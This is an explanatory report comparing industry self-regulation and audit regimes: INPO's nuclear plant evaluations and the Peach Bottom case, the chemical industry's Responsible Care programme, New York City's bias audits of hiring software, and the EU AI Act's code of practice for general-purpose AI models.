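In October 1989, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA) started Responsible Care, a safety and pollution programme that had no inspectors and let members assess themselves. American nuclear power companies had chosen a stricter form of self-regulation ten years earlier, when they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants. INPO could not fine anyone or revoke a licence, and the CMA expelled nobody for ignoring its code in the first decade of Responsible Care. Both bodies needed companies to correct faults even though neither could impose legal penalties.

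### Inspections by fellow operators

In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident thought meeting the legal requirements was not enough, and urged the industry to set and police its own higher standards. GAO, Congress's audit office, describes how the work was divided in *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991). The industry's institute (INPO) pursued the higher standards, while the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) continued to license plants, inspect them and punish violations.

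INPO evaluated each plant about every 17 months. Its teams included employees of other power companies, who watched operators and maintenance staff at work and compared what they saw with INPO's objectives. According to a file that Austin (1988) sent to the NRC on behalf of the power company Philadelphia Electric, INPO's president then sent the chief executive extracts from the inspectors' notes. The team presented its findings at a meeting with him, and the president asked to discuss the overall rating in private. Ratings ran from 1, the best, to 5. If a plant scored badly, INPO sent a small team back to check on progress and brought the next full evaluation forward.

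Once a year, INPO's president also showed the industry's chief executives the ratings of all the plants behind closed doors. A chief executive whose plant had a 5, the worst rating, had to sit among colleagues who knew that his mistakes might close their reactors, since an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. The title of Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) refers to this shared danger. The book is the first in-depth account of the industry's safety reforms, and Rees considers the industry's self-regulation a surprising success.

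INPO's reports also went to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an insurer owned by nuclear companies. NEIL covered damage to their plants and part of the cost of replacement electricity during a shutdown. It would lose money if a plant broke down, so it had its own reason to act on a bad report. In 1984 NEIL required, as a condition of insuring Philadelphia Electric, that INPO send it every evaluation of the company's reactors. But according to GAO, the insurers that covered claims from the public did not receive the reports.

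The companies that submitted to INPO also controlled it. According to INPO's description of itself in NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, its board is made up of 12 chief executives and 2 presidents, all from member companies, and elects INPO's president. A factory in Gujarat that chose its own auditor had similar control and used it to get false readings. But nuclear executives had a stronger reason to want honest results, at least about one another's plants.

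### Three years of warnings at Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric resisted criticism of its Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) for three years. In January 1988, INPO's president, Zack Pate, described this history in a letter to the company's directors, and Austin passed the letter on to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

INPO's inspectors found declining performance in December 1984 and told the company's two top executives. A year later they rated the plant 5. Managers were so defensive at the meeting that Pate sent the chief executive a special letter. In October 1986 the rating improved from 5 to 4, although the inspectors still blamed many incidents on poor supervision of the operators.

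In its June 1986 assessment, the NRC also criticised management's lack of involvement, and that November its chairman met the chief executive privately. Philadelphia Electric responded with improvement plans and a reorganisation. By the end of 1986 the company had received two years of private warnings from INPO and several warnings from the NRC, which had the power to close the plant, but none had led to lasting change.

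On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered Peach Bottom to shut down after learning that control room operators slept on shift. It learned this from General Electric engineers whom Philadelphia Electric had hired to make its operators more professional. The engineers told Philadelphia Electric's managers first and went to the NRC when nothing improved. INPO had identified weak supervision long before, but its inspectors do not seem to have discovered the sleeping. Few operators would sleep in front of a visiting inspector, so people who worked alongside them every night were more likely to see it.

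INPO still had to negotiate for information after the shutdown. In December 1987, it asked to see Philadelphia Electric's internal investigation, and the company refused. Pate phoned the chief operating officer and insisted that a safety organisation had a right to the facts. After a long conversation, the company agreed to let one INPO manager read the papers at its headquarters.

The papers, which filled about seven inches of shelf, described worse behaviour than the company had admitted. Witnesses said everyone in the control room had once been asleep at the same time. Operators had played video games on the computers and fought with rubber bands, and one crew had thrown out a quality inspector and laughed about it. The company had not written an analysis of the interviews.

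Pate concluded that senior managers had caused the problem and that moving the same people into new positions would not solve it. He asked the company to give his letter to NEIL, the plant's other owners and the head of the NRC. Sharing the letter was the strongest measure INPO had, because it ended the confidentiality that had protected the executives. In his covering letter, Austin wrote that Pate had raised no new substantive issues, but he accepted that management's response had been inadequate.

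Austin and the chief executive, James Everett, left the company in 1988. The NRC fined Philadelphia Electric $1.25 million that year and did not let the plant restart until 1989.

INPO had diagnosed the problem correctly by 1985, but the company's leadership changed only after the shutdown. By the time Pate wrote his letter, the reactors had been idle for nine months and the NRC had rejected the company's attempt to blame the plant's staff. *The Nation* (Los Angeles Times, 1987) quotes a spokesman who called the chairman's rebuke of the executives that September the strongest "tongue-lashing" he had ever heard him give. Pate's letter probably made it harder for the directors to keep the same leaders, but by then the company already needed the NRC's permission to operate.

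Peach Bottom became famous because private pressure from INPO failed there. A plant that fixed its faults after a bad INPO rating would have left little public record, so this case cannot show how often INPO succeeded without the NRC.

### Secrecy in exchange for candour

INPO did not publish its evaluations. Its officials told GAO that employees would speak less openly if their comments became public, and that companies would defend themselves instead of looking for improvements. They also expected companies to aim only for the legal minimum if outsiders could criticise them for missing a higher standard. INPO's reports listed the ways a plant fell short of excellence, which a newspaper could easily present as dangers.

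The NRC protected this secrecy while keeping some access for itself. From August 1990 its resident inspectors had to read every INPO evaluation of their plants and check that the company had reported serious safety problems to the NRC. But they could not take the evaluations away, copy them or base regulatory action on them. NRC staff acknowledged that the law might force them to disclose any report in their possession, a risk that inspectors avoided by leaving the reports at the plant.

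INPO also wrote reports about incidents that might recur at other plants and sent some to the NRC. The consumer group Public Citizen sought them under the Freedom of Information Act through its Critical Mass Energy Project. In August 1992 a federal appeals court ruled against the group. According to ELR's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), the court held that the government may withhold commercial information that a company supplies voluntarily and would not normally release to the public.

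The ruling gave volunteered information more protection from disclosure than information an agency demanded. A regulator could therefore learn more by requesting reports, as long as it kept them from the public. If it had used its legal power to demand the same reports, it would have had more difficulty keeping them secret and might have received more guarded ones.

The public lost some information as a result. The NRC normally published about 90 notices a year to warn companies about safety problems. In about 12 cases over two years, it wrote no notice because INPO had already told the industry. In one case, relief valves at three plants had the wrong settings, which could have disabled a safety system. The companies' own reports to the NRC made much of the basic information about such incidents public, but outsiders could not learn that the NRC considered the problem relevant to other plants.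 GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices whether or not INPO had issued a warning.

Public Citizen later obtained 56 INPO reports and compared them with the NRC's assessments of the same plants. According to Energy Daily's *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections*, the group concluded that the NRC had failed to address issues INPO had raised in all eight areas the group examined. INPO's standards were higher than the law required, so a fault it reported was not necessarily a violation that the NRC should have pursued. Still, the comparison was possible only because Public Citizen had obtained reports that the public was not supposed to see.

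Keeping evaluations private gets more faults fixed only if the company acts on enough of the reports. Suppose that a plant's employees know of 100 faults, and report 60 if their comments stay private but 30 if the comments will become public. If publicity makes the company fix 90% of the faults it hears about, it fixes 27. Private evaluation does better only if the company fixes more than 45% of the 60. The few people who see the private reports therefore need enough influence to make the company act. At Peach Bottom, the inspectors found many of the same problems every year from 1984 to 1987.

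Under METR's agreement with Anthropic, METR publishes its main conclusions, but Anthropic removes much of the evidence. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) published neither its conclusions nor its evidence, but it showed its ratings to the chief executive of every competing company. AI companies have not agreed to anything similar.

### A code without inspectors

The Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA) created Responsible Care because the public had lost confidence in the whole chemical industry. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), report that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Polls also showed that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so even careful companies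 lost public trust when others had accidents.

Companies had to adopt Responsible Care to belong to the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA). The programme had ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices on subjects such as pollution, emergency planning and the transport of chemicals. The codes required companies to reduce their waste continually but didn't specify by how much, so a company could comply by redesigning a production line or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the CMA a report signed by its chief executive.

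The CMA's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it contacted members that made slow progress and offered them help. One of its board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law also made the CMA cautious, because competitors who agree to punish one another can look like a cartel.

The programme might still have worked, because executives met at thousands of CMA events, where they could embarrass laggards and exchange methods for reducing waste. But a company could join for the reputation and change nothing. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists the main dangers: poor performers may join to hide among better ones, members may neglect work that nobody checks, and companies outside the programme may benefit from the industry's improved reputation without contributing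 to it.

### Whether members polluted less

King and Lenox tested these possibilities with pollution reports that American factories must file with the government. Their data covered 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of the firms took part in Responsible Care. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant would normally emit given its size and branch of the industry, and measured how far each plant was above or below that amount.

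The firms that joined were larger and better known and earned more of their business from chemicals, so they had more to gain from a better reputation. They also polluted more than other firms in the same branches of the industry. This makes it difficult to judge the programme by comparing members with non-members, because differences in their pollution may not be the result of membership.

Members of Responsible Care reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did. When King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, to remove permanent differences between firms, the effect was no longer statistically significant. This was a weak test, because only the few firms that joined or left during the period could contribute to it. King and Lenox were cautious about saying that the program had slowed its members' progress, and more confident that it had not sped it up.

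The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990 non-members improved faster than before, while members continued at their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn attention to the companies outside it. If so, non-members are an imperfect comparison group, because the programme affected them too. Members may also have measured their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

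*Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, a working paper by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, covers 2,735 plants belonging to 1,523 firms from 1988 to 2001. It is an earlier version of an article they published in 2013. To deal better with the firms' choice to join, they needed a factor that made a firm more likely to join but had no direct effect on pollution at the plant under study.

For firms with several plants, they used conditions at the other plants to predict whether a plant was in the programme. If local pressure forced Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, for example, membership would then require less extra work from Dow, so all its plants would be more likely to be in the programme. But the pressure in New Jersey should not directly change emissions at Dow's plant in Louisiana. Comparing plants whose membership varies for such reasons removes much of the bias. The method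 fails if Dow uses what it learned in New Jersey to clean up the Louisiana plant, although statistical tests showed no sign of this.

They also used a firm's membership in the previous year, which is more doubtful because whatever made the firm join might still affect its pollution. Leaving this factor out barely changed their estimate.

Before these corrections, membership seemed to raise pollution per employee by more than 20%. After them, the estimate for all plants fell to 5% and was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from a reduction of about 2% to an increase of 12%. Most of the apparent harm from membership thus reflected the kind of firm that joined. In some versions of the analysis, members still polluted 7% to 9% more than comparable plants, enough to cancel out more than a year of the industry's average improvement.

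Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's results agree with King and Lenox's that membership did not make plants much cleaner. Responsible Care covers more than toxic emissions, though, and Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that managers may have prioritised preventing another Bhopal. In separate research, they found that members had fewer accidents than they would have had outside the programme. A company has its own reasons to prevent explosions, which destroy its property and injure its workers, while the people downwind bear much of the harm from its routine emissions. A code without penalties may therefore be enough to spread good methods for doing what companies already want to do.

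### Adding outside certification

The association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, began to require outside certification in 2002. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes its reply to critics that year that it had replaced the codes with a modernised management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal government report that credits his and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving the programme.

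Neither pollution study can show whether certification worked, because the data in both end before it could have had an effect. It may not have worked, because a certifier of a management system checks that a company has procedures and follows them, and a company can do both while polluting as much as before. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger compare their results with research on Quebec paper mills that adopted ISO 14001, an environmental standard that outside auditors certify. Those mills also did not improve as much as comparable ones. Certification would be more useful if the certifier measured emissions, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

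### Promises under a regulator's eye

Companies may keep their promises better when a government regulator is watching. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had promised to police themselves under a scheme in which the Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations.

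Facilities were more likely to keep this promise if regulators closely monitored them and their competitors. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities that had often broken the rules, and so most needed to improve, were also less likely to keep it. Frequent inspections therefore seem to support self-regulation, while a direct threat may push a company into a promise it never wanted to make.

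If the same is true of AI developers, the pledges OpenAI and Anthropic made in September 2026, while under heavy political pressure, are weaker evidence of future conduct than METR's earlier reviews. But the comparison is loose, because nobody had threatened either company with a specific penalty for refusing embedded evaluators.

Fining one company can also change how others behave. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) examined water pollution from American pulp and paper mills. In the year after a regulator fined a mill, the rate of violations across the state fell by about two-thirds. The other mills responded almost as strongly as the fined mill. Warnings and other non-monetary penalties had no detectable effect.

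In the deterrence condition *g* < *p* × *P*, a fine at one mill leads neighbouring mills to conclude that *p* or *P* is higher than they had thought. The regulator therefore gets more from each fine than the improvement at the punished mill. An industry body that only embarrasses offenders at private meetings would miss much of this effect, since companies that do not attend learn nothing.

### Why INPO had more influence

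The evidence that INPO succeeded is weaker in one respect than the evidence that Responsible Care did not reduce pollution, because every American company with a working nuclear plant belonged to INPO and there are no comparable non-members. Nuclear safety also improved under pressure from the NRC, so nobody can say exactly how much INPO contributed. But the two programmes differed in ways that would have given INPO more influence over its members.

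| | INPO | Responsible Care before 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | All companies with working nuclear plants | 130 to 160 of about 1,500 chemical firms |
| Who checked | INPO staff and employees of other companies | The company itself |
| How often | About every 17 months, sooner for weak plants | Every year |
| Who learned the result | The company, other chief executives, NEIL and the NRC's resident inspectors | The CMA |
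| Consequence of poor results | Pressure from peers and the insurer; possible NRC inspection or closure | An offer of help; expulsion in theory |

The number of members affects how much each one gains by policing the rest. Suppose that an accident at any one of 50 nuclear companies would cost that company $2 billion and each of the others $100 million. A safety programme at one plant costs $40 million and lowers the chance of an accident there by one percentage point. It saves the plant's owner $20 million on average, so the owner alone would not pay for it. But it also saves the other 49 companies $1 million each, which brings the total benefit to $69 million and gives them a good reason to press the owner to act.

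Now suppose there are 1,500 chemical companies, and an accident at one would cost each of the others $1 million. The same programme would save each of them only $10,000 on average. Few executives would risk a quarrel with a supplier or customer for that. Most companies could also stay out of the association and still benefit if it improved the industry's reputation.

Nuclear companies also had less to lose by helping one another, because regulation limited the competition between them. One company could teach another how to run its control room without losing customers. Like nuclear companies, AI developers are few and share the blame for each other's accidents, but they compete for the same customers and staff. A developer that told its rivals how it had found a dangerous fault might also have to reveal how it trained the model.

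INPO inspected plants itself, while the CMA had to rely on a signed form. Even so, King and Lenox doubt that peer pressure and inspections explain INPO's success without the NRC, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They report that INPO twice revealed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which then inspected the plant itself and in one case ordered a shutdown. Chemical companies also had a regulator, the Environmental Protection Agency, but the CMA's members had mostly promised to reduce emissions that were already legal, so the agency could not close a plant for breaking that promise.

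A strong regulator can become complacent when an industry inspects itself. In 1981 the NRC sent special teams to examine the management of ten plants. After finding INPO's evaluations similar and more comprehensive, it cut these examinations to between three and six a year. By 1991 GAO had found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. The advocacy group POGO was less reassured in *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?* (1999), which quoted an NRC official who had complained in 1987 that the agency had essentially left the industry to regulate itself. Cutting inspections saved the NRC money but left it with less independent evidence about whether INPO was doing its job.

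## New York City's audits of hiring software

Under New York City's Local Law 144, an employer that uses certain software to screen job applicants or choose staff for promotion must hire an independent auditor to test the software for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit on its website and tell applicants that it uses the software. The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023, and it was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial AI systems. Employers judge for themselves whether the law applies to them, whereas companies in Responsible Care assessed their own compliance but knew that the code applied to them.

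The law places the duties on employers, although most of them lease the software from vendors. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) explains that the city can regulate employers within its borders but not software companies based elsewhere. Usually neither the employer nor its auditor has direct access to the vendor's training data. The auditor must have no financial stake in the employer or the result, but the employer still chooses and pays the auditor, as factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there.

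### What the auditor calculates

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, and its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) sets out how to calculate each group's impact ratio. The auditor calculates the group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants whom the software advances, and divides it by the highest selection rate of any group.

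Suppose a program screens 350 applicants.

| | Applicants | Advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 200 | 60 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Women | 150 | 30 | 20% | 0.67 |

If the software scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor repeats the calculation for race and ethnicity and for combinations such as Black women, and may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

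American regulators have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. The women's ratio of 0.67 is below that threshold. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.67, or even 0.3, has complied and may keep using the software. The law requires an audit but relies on pressure from job seekers and lawsuits under other laws to get faults corrected.

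The ratios can also be unreliable. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, examined all 116 audits they could find up to early November 2024, and 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants. In the example above, suppose another 50 applicants did not state their sex. The women's selection rate would be 15% and their impact ratio 0.5 if all 50 were women whom the software rejected, but 40% and 1.33 if all 50 were women whom it advanced.

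Gerchick and colleagues made the same calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledged that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to a single group. When they assumed that these applicants resembled the others, the share fell to 28%.

An audit may also contain little information about the employer that publishes it. Employers can pool their data with other users of the same software, and an auditor who has too little real data can use test data. Gerchick and colleagues found that auditors had created some test data by giving made-up applicants random scores. Random scores will show little difference between large groups no matter how biased the software is.

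### Searching 391 employers' websites

In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices as a job seeker might. Wright and colleagues gave them a random sample of 391 employers from a list consisting mostly of companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, looking through its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers then checked what the students had found and emailed the employers to ask about anything the search had missed.

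The researchers found audits from 18 employers, about 5% of the sample, and notices from 13, about 3%. Only 11 employers published both. The rates were similar among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, with 14 audits and 12 notices.

The students didn't apply for any jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. This may explain some of the missing notices but not the missing audits, which employers must post on their websites. Employers put audits in places as different as a page footer and a careers FAQ, so the students may have overlooked some, but a job seeker would have overlooked those too.

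A longer search found more audits but a similar pattern. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours over 18 months and found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500. They cite an industry estimate that more than 98% of these companies use software to track applicants, though the law may not cover much of it. Of the 25 audit reports they found from 2023, only 13 had a successor in 2024. The other employers may have skipped the yearly audit or stopped using the software.

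### Who decides whether the law applies

Wright and colleagues argue that nobody can conclude from these numbers that employers are disobeying the law en masse. The law covers software only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. Under DCWP's rule, this means the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

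Suppose two employers use the same program and give its score a weight of 40%. The first gives interviews 30% and references 30%, so the score counts for more than any other factor and the employer needs an audit. The second gives interviews 45% and references 15%, so it doesn't need an audit unless it uses the score to overrule other conclusions. Outsiders can't see these weights, and an employer can change them, or describe them differently, without changing the software.

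Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for cases in which outsiders find no audit and cannot tell whether the law requires one. The employer may not use hiring software, or may use it in a way the law doesn't cover. It may also be unaware of the law, still looking for an auditor, or withholding the result of an audit it paid for. Job seekers can therefore infer little from a missing audit.

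Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and some may have been right. But the researchers also found employers telling applicants that they did not rely solely on software, which does not by itself exempt them from the law. Hilke Schellmann, a journalist who studies hiring software, told Columbia News Service that many employers avoided audits by claiming some human involvement (*City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*, 2024). Outsiders cannot tell whether an employer applied the wrong test in good faith or deliberately, and the law offers no formal way to challenge the employer in either case.

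Wright and colleagues propose requiring audits of any software that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer says it uses the results. Some employers that barely look at the scores would have to pay for audits, but applicants and regulators could tell much more easily which employers needed one.

The law may have changed how some employers hire, even without an audit. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using hiring software for jobs in New York, though it still used it elsewhere. This ends any bias from the software in filling those jobs, but the people who replaced it may be just as biased, and no law requires an audit of them.

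### The cost of publishing a bad result

An employer with a poor impact ratio has good reason not to publish its audit. Job applicants who sue for discrimination need statistics, and a published audit supplies the kind that courts and regulators use. The law has no safe harbour to protect an employer from liability for publishing an honest audit.

Fines for failing to disclose range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, although Gibson Dunn (2023), a law firm, lists DCWP's minimum as $375. The law does not specify whether each program, applicant or job advertisement counts as a separate violation. One violation fined at the top rate for a year would cost $547,500.

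Suppose, using invented figures, that publishing a poor ratio raises an employer's chance of losing a $2 million lawsuit by 5 percentage points. Publication then costs the employer $100,000 on average. Under the deterrence condition, not publishing is cheaper unless the chance of the full $547,500 fine is above 18%. DCWP had received no complaints by September 2024, more than a year after enforcement began, according to Columbia News Service. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published in 2025.

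Wright and colleagues wrote that discrimination suits can cost far more than the city's fines. The settlement they cite is weak evidence for this. The tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 over software that rejected older applicants, which is less than a year of fines at the top rate. However, their argument does not depend on huge lawsuits as long as the chance of a fine is close to zero.

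Some evidence suggests that employers withhold bad results. Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, the threshold for the four-fifths rule. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many programs on the market, perhaps most, fail the rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of software that the law covered and then declined to publish the results. One employer had removed an audit with low ratios from its website without explaining why.

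Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits, which is closer than it looks to the earlier study's 9 low ratios out of 386. The 13 distinct reports in that study contained about 30 ratios each. If every ratio independently had a 9 in 386 chance of being low, about half of such reports would include at least one low ratio. The two results also show that many employers publish unflattering numbers, so the fear of lawsuits does not deter all of them.

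The federal government has since made one kind of lawsuit less likely. Mondaq's *AI-Assisted Hiring Is Here; So Are The Litigation Risks* describes an April 2025 executive order against disparate-impact liability, which can hold employers responsible for practices that disadvantage a group even unintentionally. That September, the federal agency that handles employment discrimination reportedly told its staff to close all disparate-impact cases.

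Private plaintiffs can still sue, and some states have written disparate-impact liability into their own laws. Mondaq's *Why AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Are More Dangerous To Employers* reports that a suit against the software company Workday on behalf of applicants over 40 across the country was still going ahead in 2026. Those applicants would learn little from an audit under Local Law 144, because it does not measure age.

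### What the state's auditors found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review of DCWP's first two years of enforcement, which ended in June 2025, and called the enforcement ineffective. DCWP relied mainly on complaints and had received two, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a software vendor's blog post. Few applicants learn that software rejected them, and those who suspect it may not know that an audit should exist.

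Complaining was also difficult. The state's auditors made 12 test calls to the city's 311 helpline, and only three reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that an operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer it was about. Their firm sells bias audits and stands to gain from stricter enforcement, but their account agrees with others.

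DCWP had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and identified one problem. The state's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the companies' auditors, the data and how companies posted the results. DCWP had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

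If all 17 were real violations, DCWP's reviewers caught about one in 17. Both sets of reviewers looked only at companies that had published something, so a company that published a flawed audit risked a check that it could have avoided by publishing nothing.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to depend on complaints. The first claim is weak because, under this law, widespread violations and widespread exemptions would produce much the same evidence. DCWP accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, track yearly audits, interview employers, and watch demonstrations of their software.

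However, Timko and Schmidt report that DCWP declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It also would not commit to investigating all the potential violations the state had found. These refusals matter more than the promises, because better handling of complaints will not reach employers nobody complains about.

The extent of DCWP's investigative powers is also unclear. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives it no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the state's auditors concluded that the law allows such investigations and that DCWP rarely conducted them. DCWP can read employers' websites without special powers, but it would need an employer's records to find out how much weight the employer gives a score.

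### Changes in 2026

DCWP has become more active under Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. It names algorithmic decision-making as one of Levine's early interests and advises companies to list the hiring software they use. DCWP still has to divide its attention among hiring software, personalised prices, hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel.

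New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. The study could show how many employers use such software, which is needed to work out how many are breaking the law.

### Why frontier developers are easier to identify

A frontier developer would find it much harder than a New York employer to claim that an audit law did not apply to it. Hundreds of thousands of employers may hire in New York, but only a few companies train the most capable AI models, and they say so publicly. Lawmakers can define these companies by computing power and revenue, as American states have done in their frontier AI laws. OpenAI could not plausibly claim to be too small, though a company just below a threshold may argue about how to count its computing power.

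Developers could still have the same freedom as New York's employers if a law left other terms to their judgement. For example, if a law required audits only of models that the developer itself considers dangerous, a developer could avoid audits by concluding that none of its models are.

Developers, like the employers, fear that audits will create evidence for lawsuits. That risk would be smaller if the law had auditors send the details to a regulator in confidence and publish only a short summary, but outsiders would then have to trust the regulator to act on the details.

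## The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks and which other companies build into their products. Developers that put these models on the market, whom the Act calls providers, have extra duties if a model has "systemic risk", meaning capabilities that could cause harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic calculations. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that providers must notify the Commission, the EU's executive body, when they know they are developing such a model.

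The extra duties include testing the model, attacking its safeguards to find weaknesses, reducing its risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting it from theft. They took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), providers have a longer transition period for models already on the market when the duties began.

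The Act lets providers do this testing themselves. The requirement to involve outsiders comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, a voluntary code written by independent experts. Providers that sign the Code can follow it to show that they comply with the Act, although *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

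### When a signatory needs an outside evaluator

A signatory to the safety chapter must assess at least four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Besides running its own tests before release, it must have qualified independent evaluators test the model for each risk, with two exceptions:

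- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to that risk.
- The signatory has failed to appoint a qualified evaluator, although it searched early (for example through a public call open for 20 business days) and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. It must then allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

To use the similarity exception, a signatory must meet three conditions. It must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin or a minor gain that does not materially raise the risk. And the signatory must have no reasonable grounds, including known differences between the models, to suspect that the new model poses a materially greater risk.

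The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code appeared or have gone through the full risk assessment, with a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers. The signatory must also have no reasonable grounds to think the model's risks are unacceptable, and must know the model well enough to compare it with the new one. The Code assumes that signatories know their own models this well. A model from before July 2025 can therefore serve as a reference even if no outsider ever tested it. The exception will probably help providers with cheaper or slightly altered versions of existing models, but not with a new model that clearly outperforms its predecessors.

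The exception for a failed search is harder to judge, because a provider may honestly find nobody available, or it could offer terms that no good evaluator would accept. Either way, it could release the model without an outside test. It would have to justify this to the AI Office, so the strength of the requirement depends on how closely the office examines such explanations.

The Code is more specific about access than most voluntary agreements between AI companies and evaluators. Evaluators should get the access their tests require, which may include the model's internal calculations, its chains of thought and a version with the fewest safeguards. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most tests. After release, a signatory must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, unless the similarity exception applies. It may not retaliate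 against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally may not delay their publications by more than 30 business days. OpenAI's contracts in 2025, by contrast, required assessors to get its written approval before publishing.

The signatory still chooses the evaluators who work before release, and they test the model rather than the company. The signatory reviews its own compliance with its safety framework every year. It sends the AI Office a report on each model by the day of release, redacted only where national security law requires. If the AI Office thinks the signatory is acting in good faith, the full report can follow up to 15 business days later. The signatory doesn't have to wait for the AI Office's approval before releasing the model.

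### Who signed and who refused

According to the European Commission, signatories to the code of practice get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than providers that prove compliance in other ways. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, adds that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The expectation of smaller fines has some legal basis, because *Article 101* (European Commission) requires officials to take a provider's commitments under the Code into account when they set a fine, but the Act doesn't specify a discount.

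A provider that refuses to sign the code of practice has the same legal duties as a signatory and must prove compliance by other means. It could rely on its own tests, since the Act does not require outside ones, but it would have to persuade the AI Office that those tests were good enough. A signatory can point to a procedure the Commission has already endorsed.

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) names Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI and Mistral AI among the first companies to sign. In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories to the whole Code, including these six and Anthropic. Meta was not on the list, and neither were the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek.

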